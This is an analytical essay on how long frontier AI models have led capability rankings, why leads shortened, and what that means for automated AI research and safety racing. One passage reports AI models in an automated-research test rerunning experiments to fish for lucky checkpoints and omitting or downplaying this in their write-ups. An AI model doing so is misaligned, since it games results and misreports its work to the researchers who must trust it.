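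Arena voters can prefer a model for reasons that benchmarks barely measure. In spring 2025, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that an updated GPT-4o had reached second place on Arena, behind Gemini 2.5. OpenAI had advertised the update as having better intuition and creativity, and using fewer emojis. Epoch AI has no score for that version, but the previous one, from November 2024, scored 13 points below o1 on the ECI.

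METR's results favor models that are good at software. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon METR had measured by the end of 2025, although it scored three points below Gemini 3 Pro on the ECI.

In June 2026 Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models were almost level on Arena, LiveBench and the ECI. *AI Benchmark Report* (2026), a news digest, reported that Claude Fable 5 was four points ahead of GPT-5.5 on Arena, while GPT-5.5 came first on LiveBench, a collection of tests. On the ECI, the two companies' best models were within a point of each other.

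The rankings differed again in September. According to a comparison by the marketing-data company Improvado, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53 on the Artificial Analysis index. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on Arena's board for agents, but its lead was within the margin of error. Only the ECI had GPT-6 Astra ahead. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 was first on the Artificial Analysis index and at or near the top of the ECI.

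These snapshots show who led the Artificial Analysis index but not for how long, and the index's scores are hard to compare over time. *AI Benchmark Report* gave GPT-5.5 a score of 76 in June, but two stronger models scored only 53 in September. The most likely explanation is that the scores come from different versions of the index. The ECI avoids this problem because each refit rescores old models too.

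### How long did the leads last?

The 35-day figure is an average from an Arena analysis that Smith, a writer for the news site AIgazine, summarized in January 2026. The comparable average for the ECI is 52 days.

If Arena's average covers the whole period from mid-2023, about 26 models must have held first place, compared with 14 on the ECI. Arena may have more leaders because it ranks many updates and settings of the same model separately. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists entries such as "claude-opus-5.5-high", which is one model at one effort level. New votes can also return an old leader to first place.

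Smith also reported that most leaders drop out of Arena's top five within five months and out of the top ten in about seven. Leaders fall at nearly the same speed on the ECI. Based on the release dates and scores in Epoch AI's September data, o1 left the top five after 156 days and the top ten after 231, while GPT-5 took 132 and 196 days. The two rankings therefore agree better on how quickly a leader drops out of the top five and top ten than on how long it stays first.

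We can rebuild a list of leaders from the original estimates in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), using each model's release date, as Lee did.

| Leader | Released | Time horizon (minutes) | Uncertainty interval | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 56 | 28–94 | 51 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 94 | 48–165 | 84 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 109 | 48–235 | 29 |
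| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 138 | 68–281 | 104 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 173 | 81–411 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 289 | 110–1,268 | – |

The median of 51 days comes from only five completed leads and depends on which models METR tested. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and published new estimates for 14 of its 33 models, which did not include Grok 4 or GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Without those two, the leads last 51, 113 and 109 days, and the median is 109.

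Which model leads also depends on the required success rate. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, compares the models by the length of task they complete 80% of the time. Claude Opus 4 and o3 shared the record of 20 minutes before GPT-5, so Grok 4 never led by that measure.

Most of these changes are also uncertain. The first model on the list whose interval lay entirely above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months later.

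### Why METR's list stops being useful in 2026

By 2026 the best models could complete nearly all of METR's tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra of METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but warned against taking the specific number literally.

With an interval that wide, the leader can change several times without the change being detectable. In November, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, a new leader arriving after seven weeks would have a time horizon about 36% longer than the last one's. An increase from 12 hours to roughly 16 is far too small to detect with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

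Choices in the analysis also affect the estimates more when few tasks are hard enough to challenge the models. In March, METR (2026) described a correction to its statistical model that cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones.

METR publishes its results on the page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it labels measurements above 16 hours as unreliable and warns readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models. After its May update, the page still had no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. A full evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, which is a large part of a typical lead.

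The size of a lead in hours can mislead even when the measurement is good. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data for 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

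METR has since added longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues still say the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

METR can still recognize a large improvement by other means. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2, the version of Claude Fable 5.2 for vetted users, and judged it substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR based this judgment mainly on one model-training task and on information from Anthropic. The judgment supports the large jump Claude Fable 5.2 made on the ECI two months later.

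### Did GPT-4 lead for a year elsewhere?

Other rankings probably don't show the same turnover. GPT-4 Turbo, the November 2023 successor to GPT-4, ranks above the original on both Arena and METR but just below it on the ECI.

Stanford HAI's report names GPT-4 as Arena's best model in May 2023. The next leader labeled on the report's chart of closed models is the January 2024 preview of GPT-4 Turbo. If that preview took first place soon after its release, GPT-4 had led for about ten and a half months. The lead was shorter if the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo had already overtaken it.

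METR originally estimated 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 and 8.5 minutes for the November version of GPT-4 Turbo. By those estimates, GPT-4 led for 237 days before GPT-4 Turbo overtook it. METR's revised estimates for the two models are almost the same, at 3.5 and 3.6 minutes, so its evidence that GPT-4 Turbo took the lead is weak.

Together, the two rankings make it more likely than the ECI alone suggests that GPT-4's own lead lasted less than a year. They don't shorten OpenAI's lead as a company, because OpenAI made both models.

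### How close are the top models?

Stanford HAI concluded that the best models are converging. In 2023, OpenAI's top model had an Arena rating of 1,322 and Google's had 1,117. The top four companies were about 97 points apart in the previous year's report and 22 in March 2026.

The standard formula for chess ratings turns these gaps into something easier to picture. If one model's rating is *d* points higher, the share of votes it should win against the other, leaving out ties, is

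$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

OpenAI's 205-point lead over Google in 2023 meant winning about 77% of votes. The 22-point gap between first and fourth place in March 2026 meant winning 53%, and the eight-point gap between Anthropic and xAI meant winning 51%. With gaps that small, a slight improvement can put a new model in first place.

Stanford HAI also expresses some gaps as percentages of the rating, which is less helpful because a rating has no natural zero. It reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% and that the gap has "effectively closed". That 2.7% is 39 points, a lead at which the American model would be expected to win about 56% of votes between the two.

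On the ECI, the gap between the two countries was much larger. The best Chinese model in Epoch AI's data for most of that month, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, was ten points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, which is almost nine months of progress. Both results can be right, because two models may answer everyday questions about equally well while only one can solve very hard problems.

Arena may also not treat every company equally. In a 2025 analysis cited by Stanford HAI, Singh and colleagues argued that developers could test several variants of a model privately and that some had more access to Arena data than others. Training on such data improved results on tests derived from Arena. Some changes at the top of Arena may therefore reflect better preparation for Arena.

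### Different subjects, different leaders

Even within the ECI, the leader depends on the subject. Epoch AI's separate scores for mathematics and software engineering use the same scale as the general index, so a mathematics score of 160 means a model does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general score of 160.

In September 2026, Lee and Barry reported these scores for the two leading models.

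| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 166 | 164 |
| Software engineering | 164 | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra also led in mathematics, with 170. Claude Fable 5.1 was second overall, but a company choosing a model to write code would have had good reason to pick it.

The split also shows how adding benchmarks could change the leader. Suppose Epoch AI added more software tests, and both models did as well on them as on the existing ones. If we treat the overall score as a simple weighted average, the two models would tie when the new tests made up this share of the total weight:

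$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{overall lead}}{\text{overall lead} + \text{deficit in the subject}}$$

GPT-6 Astra led by two points overall and trailed by three in software engineering, so new software tests would need to make up 40% of the total weight to erase its lead. With 50 existing benchmarks and equal weight for every test, that would take about 33 new ones.

Many leads on the ECI have been much smaller than two points. If GPT-6 Astra had led by 0.3 points, as GPT-5.5 Pro did over Claude Fable 5 in July, five new software tests would have been enough. Epoch AI announced more than five benchmarks in total that month. The real index isn't a simple average, but the same principle applies.

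The choice of tests can matter just as much within a subject. Epoch AI requires only two benchmarks for a subject score, so one unusual result can change the score a lot. In business software, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra led a test of automated workflows with 69%, ahead of Grok 4.6 at 67%, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol still produced the best presentations.

In mathematics, by contrast, some of the hardest tests have become too easy. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the most difficult level of FrontierMath. A better model could gain at most two percentage points on that level, so future changes in the mathematics lead will depend more on which harder tests Epoch AI adds.

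## Why are leads short, and could they grow long again?

Leads have been short since early 2024 mainly because several companies build strong models and release improvements every few weeks. Progress also sped up, but that explains less of the change. Long leads could return if progress slows, or if one company uses AI to speed up its own research and pulls ahead of its rivals.

### Jump size and speed

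The average length of a lead depends on two numbers.

$$\text{average lead in years} = \frac{\text{average jump in points}}{\text{yearly rise in the best score}}$$

In Epoch AI's July data, the best score rose by 34.4 points in the 784 days between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-5.5 Pro, or about 16 points a year. The rise came in 15 jumps that averaged 2.3 points. At 16 points a year, that works out to an average of about 52 days between jumps.

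The formula narrows down the possible explanations for short leads, but it can't identify the right one because it is true by definition. Leads get shorter only if jumps get smaller or the best score rises faster, and a faster rise makes no difference if jumps grow in proportion.

Splitting the record into periods shows which of the two numbers changed.

| Period | Rise per year | Average jump | Average lead |
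|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus | 1 point | 1.0 points | 352 days |
| Claude 3 Opus to o1-mini | 18 points | 2.4 points | 49 days |
| o1-mini to Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 points | 4.2 points | 97 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro | 15 points | 1.8 points | 44 days |

After GPT-4, the best score rose at a similar speed in every period. The two leads of more than three months in the third row came from larger jumps, and leads shortened again when jumps fell below two points.

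GPT-4's lead had a different cause. It lasted so long because the best score hardly moved for almost a year. The model that ended it was only one point better, a gain that would take 23 days at a rate of 16 points a year.

### Could chance produce this many leaders?

Scores are noisy, and with enough new models, one of them will occasionally come first by luck. Suppose capability had not risen at all since 2023, and the 168 models in the July data had arrived in random order. The first model would automatically lead. The second would have a one in two chance of beating it, the third a one in three chance of beating both, and so on. The expected number of leaders is

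$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{168} \approx 5.7$$

The real number was at least 17, counting GPT-4. The probability of getting that many by chance is less than 1 in 10,000.

The timing of new leaders is even harder to explain by chance. Without a trend, new leaders become rarer as models accumulate, because each new model has more models to beat. Epoch AI's September data contain about 110 models from before 2025 and about 100 from January 2025 to mid-June 2026. If the models had been released in random order, we would expect 0.6 new leaders in the later group, but there were 11.

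This rules out a flat trend but doesn't tell us how steep the real one is.

### How much did progress speed up?

Epoch AI tested whether the pace of improvement in scores changed between December 2021 and December 2025. It compared one straight line with two connected lines through the scores of the 17 models that had set a record on release. The best-fitting pair of lines met on 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and by 15.5 points per year after it, which Epoch AI rounds to a 90% acceleration.

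The size and date of the change are uncertain. The 90% range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the range for the date is March 2023 to August 2024. When Epoch AI repeated the comparison on 2,000 resampled datasets, two lines fit better than a single line in 80% to 90% of cases, depending on how heavily it penalized the extra complexity. Epoch AI didn't test a smooth curve that gets steadily steeper, which might fit as well as a sudden break.

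Using this acceleration to explain short leads is also partly circular. The flat year while GPT-4 led lowers the slope of the first line, and the break comes less than six weeks after GPT-4 lost the lead, so the acceleration and the shorter leads are partly the same fact. As a separate check, Epoch AI looked at METR's time horizons and found a smaller acceleration of 40%, in October 2024.

Even if the measured acceleration is accurate, it can't explain the whole change. With jumps of 2.3 points, leads would average 101 days at the earlier speed and 54 days at the later one. Faster progress could have halved the typical lead, but a fall from 352 days to about 50 must have had another cause as well.

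### Would leads be short without reasoning models?

Reasoning models are the most popular explanation for the acceleration. In September, Epoch AI fitted one trend line to record-setting reasoning models and one to other record-setting models. The slopes of these lines are the rates of 14 and six points a year used earlier.

The two lines are also 4.7 points apart on the day OpenAI released o1-mini. Reasoning therefore seems to have brought an immediate gain, worth about nine months of progress at the earlier speed, as well as a steeper trend. In its April 2026 report, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI found that three of four measures of capability sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. It warned that the effect might be smaller for tasks whose answers are hard to check, since most of its evidence came from programming and mathematics.

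But leads became short half a year before the first reasoning model came out, and they would probably have stayed short without such models. We can reconstruct what the index's leaders would have been in that case from Epoch AI's separate list of record-setting models that don't reason.

| Leader without reasoning models | Company | Released | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
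| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | 38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 96 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (September 2024) | Google DeepMind | 24 September 2024 | 28 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Anthropic | 22 October 2024 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024) | Google DeepMind | 11 December 2024 | 56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (February 2025) | Google DeepMind | 5 February 2025 | 22 |
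| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 27 February 2025 | – |

The median lead on this list is 39 days, shorter than the real median. The best score rose by 11 points over the year, more slowly than with reasoning models, but the jumps were also smaller, averaging 1.4 points.

The comparison is imperfect because some of the later models on the list may have learned from the output of reasoning models, and companies might have released different models if reasoning had never worked. Still, the list gives little reason to think that reasoning models made leads short. If anything, the large jumps by the first two reasoning models briefly made leads longer.

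### More rivals and smaller releases

The stronger explanation is that more companies can now compete. During GPT-4's lead, the closest scored model from another company, Anthropic's Claude Instant, was five points behind, or about ten months of progress at the non-reasoning trend of six points a year. By August 2026, all eight companies compared earlier were within seven months, or 7.3 points, of the best score. Only three companies were within 7.3 points when GPT-4's lead ended.

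Staggered releases can shorten leads even when companies progress at the same rate. Suppose three companies each improve at a steady 14 points a year and release a new model every six months. If they all release on the same day, the best score jumps by seven points and the winner leads for six months. If they take turns, with a release every two months, each jump is 2.3 points and each lead lasts about 60 days.

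A single company can get the same result by releasing more often, as OpenAI did. It went from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 in six numbered updates, which came an average of 56 days apart and added an average of slightly less than two points each. Anthropic also took six steps to go from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 5, an average of 71 days apart. In 2023, by contrast, OpenAI took almost eight months to follow GPT-4 with the first GPT-4 Turbo.

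Leads may be short partly because companies can improve a reasoning model without repeating the much longer first stage of training each time. They can instead add more reinforcement learning, in which the model practices on problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Competition also encourages companies to release improvements sooner, because a company that saves them for one big launch lets a rival lead in the meantime.

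It is hard to say how much each of these contributed. OpenAI replaced its own model in half of the 16 changes at the top, which suggests that frequent releases matter about as much as strong rivals. But OpenAI might have released models less often without strong rivals.

### What made GPT-4 an exception?

GPT-4 held the lead for longer than GPT-5, which led for only 61 days, but the size of its step forward doesn't seem to explain the difference. Epoch AI compared the two models using METR's time horizons and found that GPT-4's was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, while GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. Those are similar steps, and Epoch AI considers both consistent with the long-term trend.

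OpenAI had already released most of GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4 in other models. GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4 but only two points higher than o3-pro, the leader it replaced.

GPT-4's jump was large, but that can't be the main reason it led for so long. In Epoch AI's December 2025 table, GPT-4 scored about seven points more than GPT-3.5, and o1-mini later beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by a similar 6.6 points. GPT-4's rivals needed 352 days to overcome its lead, whereas DeepSeek-R1 would have overtaken o1-mini after 130 days if OpenAI had released nothing after o1-mini.

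Epoch AI's trend line for models that don't reason splits those 352 days roughly in half. GPT-4 scored about three points above the line, which didn't reach GPT-4's score until mid-September 2023, six months after the model's release. The first half of the lead reflects how good GPT-4 was for its time. During the second half, the line was above GPT-4's score, but no scored model had beaten GPT-4 yet. Even Claude 3 Opus was more than two points below the line when it took the lead.

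This division is approximate because GPT-4 is one of only ten models that determine the line. But it suggests that the long lead depended on both an unusually early model and an unusually slow response.

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, six points above the reasoning trend. The trend won't reach that level until about mid-April 2027, so the model was about five months early, nearly as early as GPT-4. But this time, a rival model joined it at the top of the index within eight days.

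### How one company could pull away

So far, competitors have responded fairly quickly to every large jump since GPT-4. The main argument that this could change is that if AI models can do much of the work of improving the next models, the company with the best AI will also make the fastest progress.

*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study posted on the website of METR's predecessor, notes that some economic models predict automated research would compress many years of progress at the current rate into months. The study also found significant disagreement about whether this would happen.

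The consequences for the lead depend on how much faster the leader is than its rivals. If the leader starts with a gap of $G_0$ points, its rivals gain $r$ points a year and it improves $k$ times as fast as they do, then after $t$ years the gap is

$$G(t) = G_0 + (k-1)\,r\,t$$

If rivals gain 14 points a year and the leader improves twice as fast, the gap grows by 14 points every year. If better models also speed up research, $k$ keeps rising and the gap grows ever faster.

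Revenue could strengthen the effect. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes a cycle in which better models bring in revenue that pays for more computing power. He estimated that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If that difference lasted, Anthropic could eventually afford more computing power than its rivals, as well as having better models.

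### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on the speed of research inside a leading company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's news report *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks conducting about 15 interviews and studying internal data on computing power, AI use and test scores, including scores for unreleased models.

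METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Reasonable changes to the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

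When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4 times. That could mean Anthropic has accelerated more than its rivals. But METR pointed out that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The public can't settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

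Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that including the unreleased models strengthens the case for a lasting acceleration. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.) With public models alone, he writes, one could claim that Anthropic made a single large step in 2026 and otherwise continued at its old speed. He also notes that the result surprised many well-informed people. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

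### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for research that AI has dramatically accelerated, and in August 2026 the company said publicly that AI had not yet accelerated its research by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version of that report, where it gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher value plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

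In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

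The statement is therefore partly a forecast. It also compares Anthropic only with its own past, so it doesn't show that the company is now faster than OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

### Can AI invent new training methods?

A company whose research has doubled in speed won't necessarily pull far ahead of its rivals. For that, the speed-up would have to keep growing, which seems to require AI that can do nearly all of the research, including coming up with ideas.

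Owen and Bye (2026) tested this directly for Epoch AI in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They asked AI models to invent a training method that would match one from a recent research paper. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The two models in the main test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, hadn't seen the paper and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 hours on a graphics processor, the type of chip companies use to train AI.

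Neither model came close. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but its method slowed training, and part of its score came from repeated runs. After correcting for both, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%. Claude Fable 5 found no real improvement.

Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments and benefited from lucky results. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned the reruns only briefly in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention its reruns at all. A human researcher would have had to check everything, which reduces the time such an AI saves.

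Newer models did better, but GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the paper during training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method from memory, though it still fell short of the original. Owen and Bye conclude that coming up with ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks.

This is one task based on one paper, and Owen and Bye stress that models had improved very quickly over the previous year. The result also doesn't contradict METR's finding, because Anthropic's researchers can work much faster than before with models that would fail on their own. The researchers can choose the ideas, hand the programming to AI and discard the misleading results.

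But that kind of speed-up has a limit. Thomas Kwa of METR explains that if coding can't substitute for the rest of a researcher's work, the rest caps the benefit of faster coding. The standard formula is

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

where $f$ is the share of time that went into coding and $s$ is how many times faster coding has become. If coding took half the time, making it ten times faster speeds up the whole job by 1.8 times, and even instant coding would only double it. Going further requires AI to take over the other half. Kwa's colleagues disagree about how strict this limit is in practice, since researchers can change how they work when code becomes cheap.

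### Why rivals might keep up

Even if research speeds up a great deal, it may speed up everywhere. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have strong models of their own to help with research. When Hong and colleagues tried to automate their own work, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place, so neither company had an obvious advantage in that kind of work.

The ECI scores also suggest that rivals have sped up. The table compares each company's best released model on 7 October 2025 with its best on 10 November 2026.

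| Company | October 2025 | November 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 147 | 174 | 27 |
| Google DeepMind | 146 | 166 | 20 |
| OpenAI | 150 | 169 | 19 |

At the trend of 14 points a year, each would have gained about 15 points. Anthropic improved the most, but the comparison ends the day after Anthropic's record and a week before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The comparison also combines scores from different refits. Claude Fable 5.2's score accounts for five of Anthropic's 27 points, and Bogaart and colleagues cautioned that it was only one data point.

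Ideas can spread quickly too. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, and within five and a half months DeepSeek, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had each released one that scored higher than o1-preview, the larger of the two. If rivals can always copy the leader's methods after a few months, the gap stops growing. For example, if a leader gains 28 points a year and its rivals follow the same path six months behind, it stays 14 points ahead.

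Anthropic's redactions imply that the company thinks its methods would help rivals, so the methods can spread. They also show that it is trying to prevent this. Reasoning models may have spread quickly partly because anyone could use one and see that the approach worked, whereas a better way of running research inside a company is harder to observe.

The remaining reply is that everyone needs computing power. AI researchers can suggest many experiments, but each one has to run on chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that new AI computing capacity has grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, compared with about six times in 2023. If the supply of chips limits progress, faster thinking will help less and less.

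This limit has been slower to appear than some expected. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could sustain the growth of reinforcement learning for only another year or two before running short of computing power. Growth in the best ECI score had not slowed by November 2026. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop research from accelerating further, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion. Computing power also limits companies unequally, so a company with more money could spend it to stay ahead.

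### What each view predicts

The formula from the beginning gives each view a rough prediction, if the average jump stays at 2.3 points.

| What happens | Rise in the best score | Average model lead | Company leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trend since 2024 continues | 14 points a year | 60 days | Keep ending as rivals catch up |
| All companies double their speed | 28 points a year | 30 days | Keep ending, probably sooner |
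| One company doubles its speed and its rivals don't | 28 points a year | 30 days | One company stays ahead |
| Progress halves | 7 points a year | 120 days | Probably get longer |

Model leads could be short even if one company pulled away from its rivals. If that company kept releasing small improvements, its models would replace one another faster than today's leaders do, and the median lead would fall. We would see the company's lead only by grouping the leading models by company.

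The company might also slow its releases, since it would have no rival to fear. One of its models could then lead for a year, as GPT-4 did, while the company kept much better ones unreleased. On the public index, that would look just like a halt in progress.

A small advantage would also take a long time to show up. Suppose Anthropic gained 28 points a year and its rivals 20. The gap would grow by one point every six or seven weeks, and a rival could still take the lead for a while with a well-timed release. Scores near the top have a margin of error of two or three points, so the gap could take four months or more to become clear.

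A large advantage should be visible sooner. If OpenAI had improved on GPT-6 Astra's score of 169 by 14 points a year, it would have matched Claude Fable 5.2's score in March 2027. If Anthropic had improved twice as fast, it would have been at 184 by then. Instead, OpenAI had a model alongside Claude Fable 5.2 at the top of the index before the end of November.

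## What do short leads mean for safety decisions?

A company that leads by seven weeks can usually spend a few extra weeks on safety work before a release without losing first place, but not the months that a lead like GPT-4's would allow. There is some evidence that short leads push companies to hurry, and some that they make a single delay matter less, because a company that loses first place can win it back with its next model.

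### How much time a lead buys

If a company finishes a model a year before its closest rival can match it, the company could spend six months testing the model and strengthening its safeguards, and still release it first. If the rival needs only seven weeks, a four-week delay uses up more than half the lead. The same delay would have shortened GPT-4's 352-day lead by only 28 days.

Seven weeks slightly understates how long a company stays ahead of its rivals, because the figure includes the times OpenAI replaced its own model. A company deciding whether to wait cares more about when a rival will overtake it. In Epoch AI's July table, 15 models after GPT-4 had led and lost the lead, and another company took a median of 72 days to beat each one's score.

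The next table shows how many of those 15 models a rival would have beaten before release if their developers had held them back.

| Extra delay | Models beaten before release |
|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 2 of 15 |
| 7 weeks | 5 of 15 |
| 3 months | 10 of 15 |
| 6 months | 14 of 15 |

These counts assume that rivals would have kept their release dates. A four-week delay would have kept only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro out of first place. But a company can't know its rivals' dates in advance, so even a short delay risks losing the lead.

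### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the tradeoff between safety and speed mathematically. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and only the winner's AI matters.

- Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum $\mu$.
- Each team chooses a safety level $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions).
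- The team with the highest $c - s$ wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ stands for enmity, or how much the team minds losing. At $e = 0$ it doesn't care who wins, and at $e = 1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

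If the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team wins, and its safety level depends on its lead $\Delta$ over the second team:

$$s_{\text{leader}} = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The safety level can't go above 1, so a leader takes full precautions once its lead is at least as large as $e$.

For example, if two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 and an enmity of 0.5, the lead is 0.2. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

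The rival gains nothing by cutting its safety when the leader has a safety level of 0.4 and so scores 0.4. To beat that score, the rival would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, for a success chance of just under 20%. If it lets the leader win, there is a 40% chance of a success that the rival values half as much as its own, which is worth as much to it as a 20% chance of its own success.

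If the leader had chosen 0.6 instead, the rival could have won with a safety level of almost 0.4. Winning that way would be worth nearly 40% to the rival, compared with 30% for letting the leader win, so a leader that careful would tempt its rival to take more risk.

Doubling the lead to 0.4 would let the leader choose a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster would fall to 20%.

### More teams and more information

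The formulas Armstrong and his co-authors derived also give the average risk across many such races. The table uses $\mu = 1$ and $e = 0.5$.

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Additional teams raise the risk in all three columns. The model has one exception outside these columns. Adding teams can lower the risk if teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

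More surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that doesn't know where it stands has no particular reason to take risks. If teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones know that they must take risks to have a chance of winning. If all teams know each other's capabilities, a leader with a close rival knows that it could lose its lead by taking many precautions. Which of these last two cases is more dangerous depends on the level of enmity between teams.

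### What the index can tell us about the model

The ECI record bears on three parts of the model: the number of teams, the size of the lead and what the teams know. By August 2026, eight companies were within about seven months of the best score, and the top two were about three weeks apart. In the model, a crowded race with a narrow lead is dangerous. Companies can see from public rankings how good their rivals' released models are, but not what their rivals are developing.

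However, the model expresses a lead as a fraction of the delay that full precautions would cause, and the index doesn't measure that delay. If full precautions would delay a company by 12 weeks, a three-week lead counts as 0.25. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.5. If full precautions would delay the company by only three weeks, the same lead would be long enough for the leader to take all of them.

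The index doesn't measure enmity either, or how the chance of disaster depends on precautions.

The assumption that the race has a single finish line fits the record worst. First place has passed between companies many times, and none had to stop competing after losing it. A company that expects another chance at the lead in a few months has less reason to take risks than one that expects the race to end. This could change if automated AI research let one company take a permanent lead, and companies that expect this may already act as if there were a finish line.

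### How long do outside evaluators get?

Companies test their own models, and many also let outside evaluators look for dangerous capabilities before release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the testing durations that companies and evaluators have disclosed. An AI model did much of the research for the list, with human spot checks, and many releases are missing because nobody published a duration.

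The table shows some of the leading models on the list, along with two Claude models that came close to the top. METR's results come from its own reports, and most of the others come from the companies' system cards, the safety documents they publish with a model.

| Model | Released | Outside evaluator | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Group of outside testers | About 10 weeks |
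| o1-mini | September 2024 | METR | 12 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
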